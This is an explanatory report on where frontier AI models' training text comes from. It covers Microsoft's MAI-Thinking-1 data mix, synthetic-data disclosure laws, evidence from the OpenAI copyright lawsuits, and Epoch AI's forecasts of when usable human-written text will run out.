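Microsoft says its own crawler obeys robots.txt but calls it only a "proprietary crawler", so site owners can't match this crawl to a user agent in their logs. Microsoft runs the Bing search engine, so some of the 1.2 trillion page visits may also have served search. Even so, the crawl is strong evidence against the idea that a developer with a low web share barely needs the web.

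#### Keeping AI text out

Microsoft scored web pages with its own AI-text detector and had people inspect sites to find those with extensive AI-generated content, then removed those sites entirely. This method would keep mostly human-written sites in the collection, including any AI-generated text on their pages.

The web pages date from September 2025 or earlier. Estimates by Visokay and colleagues imply that about 16% of web pages contained AI text by then, assuming the share rose steadily from January. Older pages and Microsoft's filters would have lowered the share in the training data, but some AI text almost certainly remained, and Microsoft says only that it made "an effort" to remove it.

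Microsoft is less clear about how it filtered code. Code makes up more than half of the training mix, and most of it came from public GitHub repositories up to June 2025, by which time many programmers were already using AI assistants. Microsoft describes filters for files generated by ordinary software tools, but it describes using its AI-text detector only on web pages. MAI-Thinking-1 may therefore have learned from a substantial amount of model-written code that people published as their own.

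#### Why the web share fell

Singh contrasts the share of web text in GPT-3's training mix (85%) with that in MAI-Thinking-1's (15%) to show how far developers have moved away from it. The direction is right, but the two figures count different things as web text. Microsoft assigned each dataset to the first category that fitted, starting with code, science and maths. A web page about physics therefore counts as science, and "web text" is roughly what was left.

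All of Microsoft's pre-training text came from web pages, PDFs on the web, books and journals, or public code. General web text, PDFs and the remaining multilingual text make up 21.2% of the mix. Science and maths, which came partly from the web, make up another 21.2%. By this broader measure, the web supplied between about 21% and 42% of the tokens, not counting code.

Code accounts for most of the change. It was 54.6% of MAI-Thinking-1's pre-training tokens, while GPT-3 had no dedicated code dataset. To choose the mix, Microsoft trained several thousand small models on different combinations and measured how well each predicted text it hadn't seen. Coding tests made up half of the score and general knowledge tests 10%. The low web share therefore comes from what Microsoft wanted the model to be good at, and not from any use of synthetic text.

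Most public code is also human writing collected from the internet, but developers can copy it without crawling web pages. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, worked from cloned repositories, which are complete copies of projects and their history.

### What the largest companies disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI publish much less. Each release usually comes with a system card or model card, a document about the model's abilities and risks, in which the developer describes the training data in a few sentences. The cards for some of their 2025 models show how little this reveals:

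| Model | Sources named | Synthetic share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | Public internet, partners' data, and material from users, human trainers and researchers | Not given |
| Anthropic's Claude 4 | Public internet, third parties, contractors, users who opted in, and data generated inside Anthropic | Not given |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | Crawled, licensed and user data, among others, and AI-generated synthetic data | Not given |
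| Meta's Llama 4 | Public and licensed data, and material from Meta's own products | Not given |
| xAI's Grok 4 | Public internet, third parties, users, contractors, and internally generated data | Not given |

Google's wording on synthetic data is the clearest. Anthropic's and xAI's descriptions of internally generated data could cover text written by employees as well as by models. Meta gave more detail about size than the others, reporting totals of roughly 40 trillion tokens for one Llama 4 model and 22 trillion for another, but it didn't say how much of either came from the web.

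The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The requirement took effect in August 2025, but models already on the market have until August 2027. Developers must name their crawlers, say when they collected the data and list the domains they scraped the most data from. They must also say whether they used synthetic data and name the models that produced it.

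Developers don't have to state in the summary what share of their training data is synthetic. They report the total amount of text only as a range, and the top range is anything over 10 trillion tokens. Suppose one company trains on 30 trillion tokens of human text plus a little synthetic text, and another trains on 15 trillion tokens, 90% of them synthetic. If both used the same generator, they could give identical answers about size and synthetic data.

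California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets behind their generative AI systems. They have to say whether they used synthetic data and may explain why, but they don't have to say how much they used. xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

A developer can therefore comply with both laws without disclosing whether its models learn mainly from other models. The laws are more useful for finding out whether a company still crawls the web, at least in Europe, where it must give names and dates. Even Microsoft withheld its full list of datasets and suppliers, citing privacy, legal, safety and competitive reasons.

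### What the OpenAI lawsuits show

Court cases have forced the disclosure of some information that OpenAI's system cards omit. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and a federal court in New York is handling its case with others brought by news publishers and book authors. On September 4, 2026, the companies and the news publishers asked the judge for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

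In the authors' cases, OpenAI (2026) told the court that training a useful model takes "hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of words", using "words" as a simpler term for tokens. It said that developers therefore gather text from the internet with the same techniques that search engines use. In the news cases, OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) names a filtered version of Common Crawl's archive and new datasets that OpenAI built from many other websites.

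OpenAI's account of how it assembles pre-training text doesn't mention text written by models. This is weak evidence that it used none, because the account is brief and the lawsuits are about copying. But arguing that its models learned largely from generated text might have helped OpenAI somewhat, and it instead told the court that they learned from an enormous volume of internet text.

PPC Land (2026) summarised the account of the publishers, who trace the scraped data through WebText for GPT-2, the larger WebText2 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and Common Crawl from GPT-3 onward. OpenAI also obtained a research collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles from 1987 to 2007, whose licence allowed only non-commercial language research, education and technology development.

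#### How many articles

The publishers are suing over more than 10.8 million works. OpenAI says that the publishers' own experts found only 6.3 million of them in training data, and that there is no evidence it copied the other 4.5 million. *New York Times Alleges Microsoft, OpenAI Knew Using News Content Was Theft* (2026), an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle, reported that OpenAI scraped more than 10 million articles, nearly a third of them from the Times. That share doesn't match the briefs, in which the Times claims 6,030,928 works, about 56% of the total.

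The 6.3 million figure could also change. The New York Times (2026), a party to the case, reported in July that the publishers' lawyers accused OpenAI of misleading the court for two years about whether it could search its training data. They asked for financial penalties, and the court had not ruled when the September briefs were filed.

CNA's *NYT alleges Microsoft, OpenAI knew using news content was theft* (2026) describes a court document, unsealed on September 17, in which the Times quotes a Microsoft director calling the use of news articles "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions". Law360's *'Astonishing Theft'* reports that Microsoft and OpenAI employees acknowledged internally for years that AI tools trained on news would probably replace publishers. These remarks show what some staff thought of the practice, but they don't measure how much of the training text came from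 news sites.

#### Which years the evidence covers

The evidence mostly concerns models that OpenAI developed between 2019 and 2024. The case covers seven models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, and the disputed Times articles run from 1928 to 2024. It excludes OpenAI's reasoning models, which depend most on reinforcement learning. The filings therefore confirm that scraped web text was central to OpenAI's models up to 2024, before the claim about synthetic data became common, but they don't show what the company did afterwards.

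OpenAI says that more than 95% of the Times articles date from before its founding in 2015, and two-thirds from before 1981. A company needs to collect such an archive only once.

The case also shows that a site's log may record little about a chatbot's use of its pages. The publishers say that ChatGPT's browsing feature made unlawful copies of their articles. According to OpenAI, more than 96% of those alleged copies involved only short extracts in Bing's search results, with no request to the publisher's site. Microsoft's Bingbot had already collected the text, so the publisher's log would show a visit from Bingbot but none from OpenAI.

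### Counting the model's own output

Pre-training mixes leave out reinforcement learning, so even a model with no synthetic pre-training text could have trained mostly on its own output.

Microsoft pre-trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of human text and mid-trained it on another 3.55 trillion tokens drawn from the same text. It then had the model make up to 128 attempts at each problem, scored them with a checker, and discarded problems that the model nearly always solved or nearly always failed. For reinforcement learning to outweigh pre-training, Microsoft would have had to train on more than 30 trillion tokens of these attempts, or 33.55 trillion counting mid-training.

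Microsoft doesn't give a total, but a rough upper limit can be calculated from its settings. Each training step used up to 7,040 sequences, and short attempts could share a sequence. If every sequence held 128,000 tokens, the longest attempt Microsoft allowed, a step would cover about 0.9 billion tokens. Reaching 30 trillion tokens would then take about 33,000 steps.

Microsoft says that its reinforcement learning ran for "many thousands of steps", and it trained three specialist models this way before combining them, so a total of 33,000 steps is possible. But the average step must have been much smaller than the ceiling, because Microsoft limited attempts to 8,000 tokens at first and raised the limit in stages. No step could include more than 12,000 attempts, so if attempts averaged 15,000 tokens, a step would cover at most 180 million tokens, and 30 trillion tokens would take about 167,000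 steps. Pre-training therefore very probably supplied most of the tokens.

#### Tokens or compute

Counting compute can change the answer. For example, if the training system discarded half of what a model like this one wrote, the model would have to write 18 trillion tokens to train on 9 trillion tokens of its own attempts.

Training on a token takes roughly three units of compute, compared with one for writing a token, because the system also has to work out how to adjust the model. But a model writes its tokens one after another, which uses the chips less efficiently, so writing a token might take as much machine time as five units. The figures of 9 trillion, 18 trillion and five units are invented for this example.

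| What is counted | Pre-training and mid-training | Reinforcement learning | Share for reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens the model trained on | 33.55 trillion | 9 trillion | 21% |
| All tokens, including discarded attempts | 33.55 trillion | 18 trillion | 35% |
| Calculation | 101 trillion units | 45 trillion units | 31% |
| Machine time | 101 trillion units | 117 trillion units | 54% |

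Reinforcement learning makes up 21% of one training run by one measure and 54% by another. A company could therefore use half its computing power for reinforcement learning and still have a training set that is mostly human text.

Singh cites an interview in which the head of Xiaomi's MiMo laboratory described roughly equal computing budgets for pre-training and post-training. Singh also said that reinforcement learning took more compute than all other training for Composer 2.5, a coding model from Cursor. However, Cursor's public description combines reinforcement learning with other additional training, so it doesn't confirm this.

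The makeup of post-training data also depends on whether it is measured in samples or tokens. Microsoft combined its three specialist models by training a single model on the text they had written. General helpfulness and safety examples were 33% of the samples in that mixture but only 2% of the tokens, because the maths and coding answers were much longer.

In this step, a model did learn directly from other models' writing, although all of them descended from the same base model. The amount was small. When Microsoft used the same method earlier, it found that about a million examples were enough. Even a million examples of the maximum length, each used four times, would total about 0.5 trillion tokens, less than 2% of the pre-training total.

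#### Where the problems came from

A third way to count is by the source of each problem. Microsoft collected more than 5 million science and maths problems from textbooks, academic PDFs, online forums, competition archives and data suppliers. It also collected 160,000 competitive programming problems. For software engineering, it produced 265,617 tasks from an initial set of 102 million proposed code changes on GitHub. The model could attempt each task, and a program could check the result.

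Models generated another 130,000 tasks to train MAI-Thinking-1 to use software tools such as travel-booking systems. These make up about 2% of the tasks in these four groups. The synthetic share is higher than that, because Microsoft also generated some of the software and instruction-following tasks but doesn't say how many. It also used models to rewrite many of the human-written problems, for example to turn multiple-choice questions into open ones.

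Counting training data by source gives very different results from counting it by token. If a model makes 128 attempts at one textbook exercise and each is 10,000 tokens long, it writes 1.28 million tokens. All of them are synthetic, but they exist because a person wrote the exercise and a developer obtained a copy.

Other models also influenced the training without writing any of the text. Microsoft graded many of the attempts with test suites and mathematical software, but often relied on an AI judge where a program couldn't check the answer. To grade helpfulness, it used a model trained on people's ratings. Measures based on tokens or sources would not include these judgements.

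## Whether human-written text is running out

Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of human text. If developers multiplied their datasets by 2.5 every year, they would need 75 trillion tokens after one year and nearly 190 trillion after two. At that rate, they would eventually need more text than the public internet holds.

Training on a document doesn't use it up, so any number of developers can train on the same page, a property that *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) calls nonrivalry. This makes text unlike gold, although Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the best-known forecast of when text will run out, compared the race for it to a "literal gold rush" that depletes a finite resource, according to PBS's *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data* (2024). Text "runs out" when a single training run uses all the suitable public text, so that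 the next run can't be bigger without another source. The date depends on the stock of human text available now and the flow of new text that people add each year.

### How Epoch AI estimates the stock

Most articles that predict when human-written text will run out give the same range, 2026 to 2032. It comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, rewritten in 2024), a paper from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

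The researchers first estimated the number of web pages. Google doesn't publish the size of its index, so they picked 100 common and rare words and looked up how many results Google reported for each. They compared those counts with how often each word appears in a large sample of clean web text. If a word is on 1% of the sampled pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The median estimate across the 100 words was 250 billion, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

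An average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text. At about four bytes per token, that is around 1,750 tokens per page, or about 440 trillion tokens across 250 billion pages. The paper's median is 510 trillion because it comes from repeating the calculation many times with values drawn from each number's uncertainty range. The 95% interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

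Much web text is of poor quality. In earlier experiments, models performed best after researchers had discarded most of a crawl, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss in performance.

Training a model on the same text again also helps, though less each time. Earlier research estimated that repetition could make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its size. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the top of that range to 5, because reaching 15 would take so many passes through the data that training would be very inefficient.

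Multiplying these figures gives a stock of between about 150 trillion tokens (510 trillion × 10% × 3) and about 1,000 trillion (510 trillion × 40% × 5). Middle values of 20% and 4 give about 400 trillion. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in a summary with the same title, estimate about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The 300 trillion therefore includes repeats. By the same middle values, there are about 100 trillion tokens of distinct usable text, and the rest comes from training on that text several times. Developers count repeats differently, which makes comparisons harder. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the raw tokens in each source, the number of passes, and the "effective" tokens after repetition. It counts a source of 10 billion tokens used five times as 50 billion, but Epoch would count it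 as less, because the model learns less from later passes.

Microsoft's crawl provides a rough check on these numbers. It contained 190 billion pages after duplicates and near-duplicates were removed, close to Epoch's 250 billion. But Microsoft then kept only about one in 16 of the general English pages. Applying that rate to the 510 trillion tokens would leave 32 trillion, or roughly 100 to 160 trillion if the text is reused in training, near the bottom of Epoch's range. The true figure is probably higher, since Microsoft selected science, maths and programming pages separately. The size of the stock depends heavily on how strictly a developer filters pages.

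### When one training run would use all of it

To forecast demand, Villalobos and colleagues combined two methods. They fitted a trend to about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 and found that datasets grew about 2.4 times a year. They also worked out how much data a given amount of computing power calls for. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* calculations. By the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, *N* is *D* ÷ 20, so the compute *C* is 6*D*² ÷ 20. Rearranging gives:

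*D* = √(20*C* ÷ 6)

Training data grows with the square root of compute, so a developer with four times the compute needs only twice the text. "Will we run out of data? Limits of LLM scaling based on human-generated ..." estimated that training on about 400 trillion tokens would take 5 × 10²⁸ calculations, and projected that developers would reach that scale in 2028. Averaging this method with the paper's other one also gave a median of 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

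A simpler formula gives nearly the same answer. If datasets grow by a constant factor each year, then:

years left = ln(stock ÷ current dataset) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

If the stock is 300 trillion tokens and datasets grow 2.5 times a year from the current 30 trillion, one training run would use the whole stock in about 2.5 years (ln(10) ÷ ln(2.5), or 2.303 ÷ 0.916). The low estimate of the stock gives 1.3 years and the high estimate gives 3.8. Counting from MAI-Thinking-1's release in June 2026, that puts the date around the end of 2028, with a range from autumn 2027 to spring 2030.

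The highest estimate of the stock of human-written text is ten times the lowest, but this moves the projected date of running out by only 2.5 years, because demand grows tenfold in that time. Growth in the stock matters little for the same reason. If it grew by 10% a year, the gap would be 2.8 years instead of 2.5.

Developers sometimes "overtrain" a smaller model, training it on more text so that it costs less to run. By the same formula, overtraining by a factor of 5 takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much data for the same compute. At Epoch's growth rate, that brings the date forward by about 11 months, and Villalobos and colleagues gave 2027 for this case. Overtraining by a factor of 100 takes ten times the data and moves the date to 2025. Meta overtrained Llama 3-70B by a factor of 10.

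### The growth factor, and why one run can mislead

Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* put the growth of training datasets at 2.7 times a year, while Epoch's list of language models and their datasets gives 3.7. Epoch also found that the computing power used to train the largest models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which implies that compute-optimal datasets would grow by √5, or about 2.2 times, a year. The table gives the years left before text runs out at each rate, starting from a current training run of 30 trillion tokens.

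| Growth per year | 100 trillion stock | 300 trillion stock | 1,000 trillion stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2 times | 1.5 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| 2.4 times | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 2.5 times | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 2.7 times | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 3.7 times | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

The larger models in Epoch's list fit a growth rate in training tokens of about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-3 is listed with 370 billion tokens in May 2020 and Alibaba's Qwen3 with 36 trillion in April 2025, which is 97 times as many in 4.9 years.

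Since then, the published sizes have stopped growing. MAI-Thinking-1 used 30 trillion tokens in 2026, fewer than Qwen3, and Arcee's Trinity Large used 17 trillion. If dataset sizes have levelled off, the formula no longer gives an end date. But the companies with the largest computing budgets mostly don't publish their dataset sizes, so the trend among them could be quite different.

There are two plausible reasons for a slowdown, and neither is a lack of text. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, AI companies ran short of chips, and they found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance than bigger pre-training runs. The main one is reinforcement learning, which needs very little human text. Epoch estimated that the reasoning training for DeepSeek's R1 used tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and generated trillions of tokens of text.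 Transformer presented the slowdown as a pause, and researchers at Epoch expected GPT-6 to return to the old trend.

Epoch lists a training dataset of 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025. That is four times as large as any other model's. If datasets grew from that size at 2.5 times a year, they would have reached 300 trillion tokens, the whole stock, by about May 2026. But the 150 trillion figure looks like an estimate worked backwards from compute. The model uses about 5 billion of its parameters for each token, and dividing the listed compute by six times that number gives roughly 150 trillion. Some of the compute probably went to reinforcement learning, so the amount of human text could be far smaller.

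The 30 trillion tokens used for MAI-Thinking-1 are too high a starting figure, because over half of them were code, which Epoch's stock mostly leaves out. Between 6 and 13 trillion were web pages, PDFs and science texts from the web. With those numbers, the formula gives 3.4 to 4.3 years instead of 2.5.

Synthetic text also stretches the supply of human-written text. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports a full mix of 20 trillion tokens, of which the model trained on a proportional sample of 17 trillion. If the mix included all 8 trillion synthetic tokens, the model trained on about 7 trillion of them and 10 trillion tokens from human sources. The synthetic share would then be about 40%, a little less than Arcee's announcement implied.

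### Whether it has already happened

According to Epoch's revised estimates, human text was far from running out in 2024, the approximate date given in both Ilya Sutskever's "peak data" remark and Elon Musk's claim that developers had used it up. The largest 2024 dataset on Epoch's list has 18 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the lowest estimate of the stock.

The claim matches Epoch's earlier forecast. *Will we run out of ML data?*, Epoch's summary of the 2022 version, predicted that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. At the time, Epoch estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, half from the web and half from sources such as books and scientific papers. Two findings later led Epoch to revise its forecast. Carefully filtered web text trained models better than curated collections, which raised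 the estimate fivefold, and training on the same text repeatedly did little harm, which raised it by another two to five times.

Sutskever and Musk may therefore have been roughly right about books, papers and the best websites, but wrong about usable text in general. Some articles still combine the old forecast with the new one. 爱范儿's *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), a Chinese article about AI running out of data, says high-quality text could run out in 2026 and public text as a whole between 2026 and 2032. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* notes that Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, also gives the 2026 to 2032 range for "peak data". All these dates come from Epoch, so the articles add no independent evidence.

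*大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, argues instead that the supply of free, lawful, good public text is shrinking quickly after years of scraping. Scraping leaves the text in place, but the supply shrinks when sites refuse crawlers. More than half of reputable news sites disallow GPTBot, so a developer that obeys robots.txt has access to less text than the 300 trillion tokens in Epoch's estimate, which doesn't account for permission.

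OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* argues that "AI has run out of data" is the wrong description, because developers have so far drawn mostly on the public web. OpenMined builds software for analysing private data without copying it, so it has an interest in this view. Silicon Canals, a European technology site, calls Epoch's range a forecast of "diminishing novelty" and points out that people will keep writing after a training run has used the whole stock of text.

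Epoch's *AI in 2030* still puts the stock of human-written text between 100 and 1,000 trillion tokens and says the largest runs could use all of it before 2030. It expects data in general to last, because developers can turn to images, audio, video and synthetic text. Epoch's 2024 paper had counted images and video as equivalent to about 1,650 trillion tokens and concluded that they wouldn't prevent a shortage. The later report says they might enlarge the stock tenfold or more, if training on them helps as much as training on text does. By the formula, even a tenfold increase would delay the shortage by only 2.5 years.

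### Private text and other languages

People write far more than search engines can index. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the whole web, including closed platforms, contains 3,100 trillion tokens of text, six times as much as the indexed web. They took the text that people uploaded in 2024, between 180 and 500 trillion tokens, scaled it by the number of internet users in each earlier year, and added up the years.

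Their platform-by-platform check is much rougher. They estimated Facebook's stock at 100 trillion tokens and, since Facebook has 3.6% of web traffic, inferred a total of about 3,000 trillion for closed platforms. The same method gives 140 trillion when applied to Reddit. The average they used, 760 trillion, could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

The estimate for private messages is based on 100 billion messages a day on Meta's apps, averaging 5.66 words each, and comes to 165 trillion tokens a year. This appears to be a mistake. A token is about 0.8 of a word, so 5.66 words make about seven tokens rather than the 4.5 used in the calculation, and the total should be nearer 260 trillion.

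The correction makes little difference, because developers are unlikely to get most of this text. Villalobos and colleagues expect legal challenges over privacy, lower quality than web pages, and rival owners who won't pool their text. They estimate that even using all of it would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half.

The stock of text also varies widely between languages, which a single worldwide total does not show. English accounts for about 45% of Common Crawl's pages, though another estimate puts it at 20% of the web. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese accounts for just 1.3% of web content and that the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. If 1.3% of the 510 trillion tokens are Chinese, there are under 7 trillion Chinese tokens, of which perhaps 1.3 trillion are good enough to use. A developer that wanted half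 of a 30-trillion-token run in Chinese would need 15 trillion, more than ten times the usable amount.

Chinese writing inside apps that search engines can't index would raise that total. But for most languages other than English, the shortage that forecasters expect around 2028 has probably already begun. Dutch publishers have supplied news articles to GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, to give it more good Dutch text.

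### How much new text people write

Villalobos and colleagues assumed that the text on the indexed web grows slowly, by between 0% and 10% a year. They couldn't measure the rate directly, but Google's index had stayed about the same size for a decade. Between 2% and 16% of links stop working each year, so new pages may roughly replace lost ones. Google may also cap the index and drop its least useful pages. At 10% growth, the web would gain 51 trillion raw tokens a year, of which about 10 trillion would be usable.

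In 2024, Common Crawl's archive held over 250 billion page copies from 75 billion distinct addresses, according to Villalobos and colleagues. Microsoft processed about 300 billion Common Crawl pages, collected up to September 2025, and found about 100 billion distinct addresses. So Common Crawl added something like 25 billion addresses it had never visited in roughly a year and a half. At 1,750 tokens per page, that is about 30 trillion raw tokens a year, or 6 trillion usable ones.

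This is a crude measure, since both address counts are rounded and Microsoft's may not match Common Crawl's own. An address new to the crawler can also lead to an old page or a copy of one. Machines also write some of the new pages, including about half of new articles by Graphite's estimate. All of these problems except the rounding make the flow of new human text look larger than it is.

Even 10 trillion usable new tokens a year is small compared with the growth in demand. Going from a training run of 30 trillion tokens to one of 75 trillion takes 45 trillion more in a single year, while training on each new page four times would supply at most 40 trillion. Once a run has used the whole stock of human text, datasets of it could grow by at most about 10% a year, down from 150%.

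Some of the most useful sites are also getting fewer contributions. 爱范儿 reports that new questions on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell from over 200,000 a month to under 50,000. It blames ChatGPT, but it gives 200,000 as both the 2014 peak and the level when the fall began in late 2022, so some of the decline probably came before ChatGPT.

One study followed 24,304 active contributors for 17 months after ChatGPT's release. Contributions fell by about 35%, and the most skilled and respected users were more likely to leave. The share of unanswered questions rose from 19.9% to 25.7%.

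The drop in Stack Overflow questions removes very little text. If each question and its answers run to 1,000 tokens, 150,000 fewer questions a month means 1.8 billion fewer tokens a year, or 0.006% of a 30-trillion-token training run. The loss matters because experts answered questions there about problems with current software, and other experts voted on whether the answers worked. Rephrased versions of old answers don't contain the fix for a bug in a program released last month.

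### What companies pay for

AI companies buy text as well as crawl it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas documented deals for training data from 2020 to 2025, some worth hundreds of millions of dollars. They identified five pricing methods, ranging from per-item licences to commissioned work, and found that most deals leave out the material's creators. They attribute the deals to AI companies running out of public data.

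Legal risk is a simpler explanation than scarcity for many licences, because a company may already have a copy of a publisher's articles and be buying the right to keep using them. Publishers have also started to sell different uses separately. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes an academic publisher that lets AI research tools look things up in selected books but withholds the right to train on them. Payments for that kind of access don't show whether training text is running short.

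The trade in printed books is stronger evidence that companies want text they can trust. *Old books are now prime AI training data* (Toohey, 2026) reports that ISBNdb, which runs a database of books, sells AI companies scans of between 1,000 and a million books printed before 2022, and promises secrecy. It cuts off the spines and scans the loose pages, as Anthropic did with millions of books. One bookseller's weekly sales rose from about 20 books to hundreds within a few months. He inferred that the buyers were AI companies because they ignored price, so he may be wrong about some of them. 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* reports that booksellers' sales rose fivefold.

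The books that AI developers buy add little text to a training run. Villalobos and colleagues measured a sample of 301 digitised books and found an average length of about 590,000 characters, or 140,000 tokens. A million such books would supply 0.14 trillion tokens, less than 0.5% of a 30-trillion-token run, so developers are unlikely to buy them just to enlarge a dataset. Books printed before 2022 are edited, often missing from the web and certain to contain no ChatGPT text. Web pages archived before ChatGPT also contain none and are far more plentiful, so buyers probably care about quality and new subjects as well as the date.

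Companies also pay experts to write text to order. Snorkel AI, which once sold tools for labelling data, now sells finished datasets. 姚 reports that its valuation tripled in a year to more than $3.5 billion and that its revenue rose 18-fold. Programs and models generate most of the data, guided by standards that experts set and a small set of real examples. In one medical project, specialists wrote eight rules for classifying cancer patients' records and labelled 3,200 records by hand to test them. Snorkel's customers therefore pay mainly for expert judgement and only a little for human-written text.

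The data suppliers Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing used to sell mainly human-made data. Epoch AI now lists them among the companies that build reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks with a way to score each attempt. One founder told Epoch that it was hard to know whether customers used these environments for reinforcement learning or to produce model-written answers for training by imitation.

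There is less evidence about companies' internal records. Silicon Canals expects technical documents and customer-support conversations to gain value as developers find less unseen text on the open web. It also warns that many private archives are repetitive, sensitive or impossible to use lawfully. Its example of an actual supply arrangement, for GPT-NL, involves Dutch news text rather than internal company records.

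The purchases suggest a shortage of particular kinds of text, such as expert work, recent writing, books that aren't online and languages with few web pages. They are weak evidence of a general shortage, partly because several of the strongest claims come from companies that sell data.

Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that top AI companies spent far more on compute than on data, and said they would expect this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. That reversal doesn't seem to have happened. Epoch estimates that a single data centre Amazon built for Anthropic cost $35 billion, ten times the valuation of the data company Snorkel.

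But low spending could also mean that companies can't buy general text at a reasonable price. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, every day for a year, would write 70 trillion words. That is about 88 trillion tokens, slightly more than the trend predicts for one training run in mid-2027. The wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars.
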